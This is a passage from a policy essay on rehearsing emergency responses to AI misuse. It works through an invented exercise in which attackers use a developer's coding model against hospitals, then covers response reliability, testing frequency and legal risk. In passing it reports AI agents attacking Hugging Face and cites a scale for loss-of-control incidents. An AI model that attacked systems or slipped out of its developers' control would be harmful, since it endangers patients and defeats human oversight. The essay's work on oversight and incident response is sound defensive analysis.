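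If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. When Mengesha and colleagues rate an action, they consider whether it can reach its target, and a restriction cannot reach those copies. The exercise would have to practise other measures, such as warning likely victims, asking download sites to remove the files and getting companies that host the model to block the attackers.

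Attackers can also use several models. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial companies, a hacker allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relays Axios's reporting, adds that the hacker reportedly asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell the data. Restricting one of these models would have left the hacker with the others.

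The evidence may be classified, and Gekker and colleagues note that AI developers have limited access to classified intelligence. They want governments to vet more of the developers' staff. A company would need someone with security clearance on duty at all hours, or a government official who could quickly release an unclassified summary.

Several governments may also contact a developer at once with different requests. Chatham House argues that international institutions can prepare crisis procedures and activate them without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks that involve AI. A developer could tell governments in advance how it will handle conflicting requests. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination essential but leaves it out of his framework, so an exercise could usefully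 cover it.

### A worked example

In this invented exercise, a developer called Alder has released a model that can write and run code, and attackers are using it to break into hospital networks. The exercise starts at 22.00 on a Sunday. Alder, a cloud host, a reseller, a hospital, the national cyber centre and a police force from another country have agreed to hold it within three months, but only one person at each organisation knows the date. Those people do not take part in the response, and any of them can stop the exercise if a real emergency occurs.

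The organisers have opened 40 test accounts across Alder's own service, the cloud host and the reseller, so no real customer loses service. Players must restrict these accounts with the tools and permissions they would use for real customers. A program tries to use each account once a minute, which lets the organisers see when each restriction takes effect without relying on an engineer to report it. Every caller begins by saying that the call is part of an exercise. This makes the exercise less realistic but prevents anyone from withdrawing the real model by mistake.

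| Start | Inject | Who must answer | Decision | Pass standard | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.00 | An analyst at the cyber centre asks Alder to stop the attacks | Alder's duty responder | Whether to open an emergency response | Reach someone who can do so within 15 minutes | 9 minutes: pass |
| 22.12 | A controller posing as a ministry official orders Alder to withdraw the model for everyone | Alder's duty responder | Whether the order is genuine | Check through a number already on file within 10 minutes, and do not obey meanwhile | 14 minutes; order refused, but late |
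| 22.18 | Alder's logs suggest that the accounts belong to a security firm with permission to test hospitals | Alder's incident executive and the cyber centre's duty director | What to restrict, and on what evidence | Decide within 30 minutes of first contact | 42 minutes: late |
| 22.51 | The executive orders the restriction | Duty engineers at Alder, the cloud host and the reseller | How to apply it on each service | Restrict every test account within 60 minutes | 7, 43 and 75 minutes: late at the reseller |
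| 23.05 | A hospital says the restriction has stopped its blood-test system | The hospital's duty manager and Alder's customer manager | Whether to exempt the hospital or have it work by hand | Have a safe alternative running within 30 minutes | 24 minutes: pass |
| 23.15 | Police in another country ask Alder to leave the remaining accounts open so they can trace the attackers | Alder's executive, the duty director and the foreign duty officer | Whose request comes first | Get all three on one call within 20 minutes, without pausing the restriction | 26 minutes: late |
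| 01.30 | Alder reports that a new filter stops the attacks | Alder's executive and the duty director | Whether to restore service | Decide within 60 minutes, and restore only services where a repeat of the attack fails | 50 minutes: pass |

The response took 126 minutes from the first call to the last confirmed restriction, 21 minutes over the combined limit of 105. Contact took 9 minutes, the decision 42 and execution 75.

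Obeying the forged order would help the attackers, because hospitals that use the model would lose it in the middle of an attack. An AI can imitate an official's voice, so the responder should not have to judge whether the caller sounds genuine. He calls the ministry on a number already on file, as he did with the cyber centre after the analyst's call. He passed that part of the test but was four minutes late because the file had no weekend number for the ministry.

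The longest delay before the order came while Alder waited for evidence. The cyber centre has secret intelligence that the accounts belong to criminals, while the activity in Alder's logs looks like lawful security testing. Alder asked for proof at 22.18, and the duty director did not release an unclassified summary until 22.43. Those 25 minutes were more than half the decision time, so the most useful fix is for the government to make. Before the next exercise, the cyber centre could authorise its duty director to release such summaries without consulting anyone else.

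The two sides could also agree in advance how much evidence each measure requires. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades signs of lost control, from isolated incidents at level 2 through consistent patterns at level 3 to widespread incidents and measurable harm at level 4. A similar scale for criminal misuse might let Alder suspend a few accounts on thin evidence, since a security firm can probably wait an hour for access more safely than a hospital can wait for an attack to be stopped. It might require more evidence before Alder restricted everyone. Alder's executive could then have blocked the suspicious accounts at 22.18 and argued about the wider measure afterwards.

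In some runs, organisers should have the accounts really belong to the security firm, so that the right decision is to leave them alone. Otherwise players would learn that the government is always right, and the exercise would test only how quickly they obey.

Alder's executive decided to block the accounts and, because the attackers could open new ones, to stop the model from running code for all customers. The engineers applied both measures to the test accounts. The reseller's engineer had no way to switch off a single feature and spent most of the 75 minutes looking for someone who could. Alder could solve this by keeping direct control of the feature and writing that into its contract with the reseller.

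The hospital used the code-running feature to sort its blood tests. Exempting the hospital immediately might have let the attackers back in if they had stolen its password, so staff sorted the tests by hand while Alder checked the account. A controller simulated the failure, but the manager had to find the real instructions for manual work and find staff to carry them out.

The foreign police's request to keep the account open was reasonable, since it might have led them to the attackers. Alder had agreed beforehand to stop immediate danger to patients first and to preserve its records for investigators. It followed that rule, but took 26 minutes to get everyone on the same call.

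Restoring service needs as much care as restricting it. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original danger, and suggests restarting in a limited "safe mode" while checks continue. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four days after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. Alder's organisers therefore repeated the simulated attack before service returned. The attack failed on Alder's service and the cloud host, and both came back with extra monitoring. It still worked through the reseller, which stayed restricted.

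### How much testing is enough

An emergency response is a chain of steps, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose five independent steps must all succeed: the duty desk answers, the responder confirms the caller's identity, the executive decides, every company applies the restriction, and someone confirms that it works. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all five do is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

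The response would therefore fail in more than one emergency in five, even though each step looks reliable. For the whole response to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to work about 99 per cent of the time. Some scenarios in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues required twelve capabilities. A response with twelve necessary steps, each 95 per cent reliable, would succeed only 54 per cent of the time.

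The steps are not fully independent. One telephone failure could stop the duty desk, the executive and the reseller from talking to each other. If failures tend to coincide, the whole chain will succeed more often than the product of the steps' success rates. With five steps at 95 per cent each, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 75 to 95 per cent. The same telephone failure would also disable a backup that used the same network. An equally reliable, independent backup for each step would raise the chain's success rate to about 99 per cent.

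It also takes many tests to show that a single step is reliable. Suppose officials call a duty desk 30 times without notice and someone answers in time every time. A desk that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of such a perfect run:

(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95 per cent confidence, the officials can rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent. They would need 59 successful calls in a row to rule out rates above 5 per cent, and 299 to rule out rates above 1 per cent. A single success, such as one good national exercise, rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

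The calculation assumes that the calls come at random times and that the desk's reliability does not change. Thirty calls on weekday afternoons would reveal little about Sunday nights. If the company reorganises its duty rota, the earlier results become less informative. Each developer also needs its own tests, since one company's prompt answers are no evidence that another will answer promptly.

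Nobody could run a full exercise 59 times, but a government could make 59 short calls to each developer in a little over a year. Frequent small tests should therefore accompany rare large exercises. A reasonable programme might include a weekly call at a random hour, a monthly restriction of test accounts on every service and a quarterly practice release of secret evidence. A full exercise every year or two would test what the small tests do not, such as whether a responder dealing with a forged order still has time for the real one.

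Jackson (2026) suggests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. If they do, frequent testing will matter more. Developers also replace models within months, and each new model may come with features, hosts and resellers that the last full exercise did not cover.

### Cost, secrecy and legal risk

The small tests cost much less than large exercises. A five-minute call every week would occupy a duty desk for less than four and a half hours a year. Building test accounts and a safe way to restrict them would take more work, which would be a greater burden for a small developer than for a large one.

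Staff might also start to assume that every call is a test and respond slowly to a real one. For a simple call, the official can avoid this by revealing that it is a test only after the responder has opened an emergency response. If a test could lead an engineer to restrict real customers, the official needs to say at the start that it is a test.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A criminal who learned that Alder's reseller took 75 minutes to act would have good reason to buy access there. Mengesha and colleagues argue that publishing gaps in a government's capabilities does little harm because an adversary could work them out anyway. Their argument is fairly convincing for a missing legal power, but not for one reseller's response time. Such details are better left to a confidential audit. Organisers can protect intelligence sources by inventing the secret evidence, while still making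 officials follow the real procedure for releasing it.

Competition law mainly affects exercises with more than one developer. If rival companies agreed which customers or resellers to cut off, a competition authority might suspect them of using an emergency to exclude a competitor. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting rules on who may take part, legally protecting companies that share security information in good faith, and keeping this work separate from discussions of products and business. Most of the small tests avoid the problem because they involve a government, one developer and that developer's own suppliers.

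A developer that restricts its model quickly may lose customers to a slower rival, particularly if it acts on a false alarm. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by requiring every large developer to take the same tests. A voluntary scheme would be easier to start, but the companies with the weakest arrangements would have the most reason to stay out.

Fear of liability may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A failed test leaves a written record that the company knew about a weakness, which could help someone who sues after a real attack. A customer might also sue if the company cut off their access because of evidence that turned out to be wrong. Some lawyers will therefore advise against testing, or at least against writing down the results.

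Legislators could protect companies that record failures honestly or restrict a model in good faith at a government's request. US law already gives utilities some protection when they obey an emergency order. The new protection should not cover a company that finds a serious fault and leaves it unrepaired, or companies could use the tests to avoid responsibility. Until such a law exists, a developer can use test accounts, and its contracts with customers, cloud hosts and resellers can give it the right to impose emergency restrictions.
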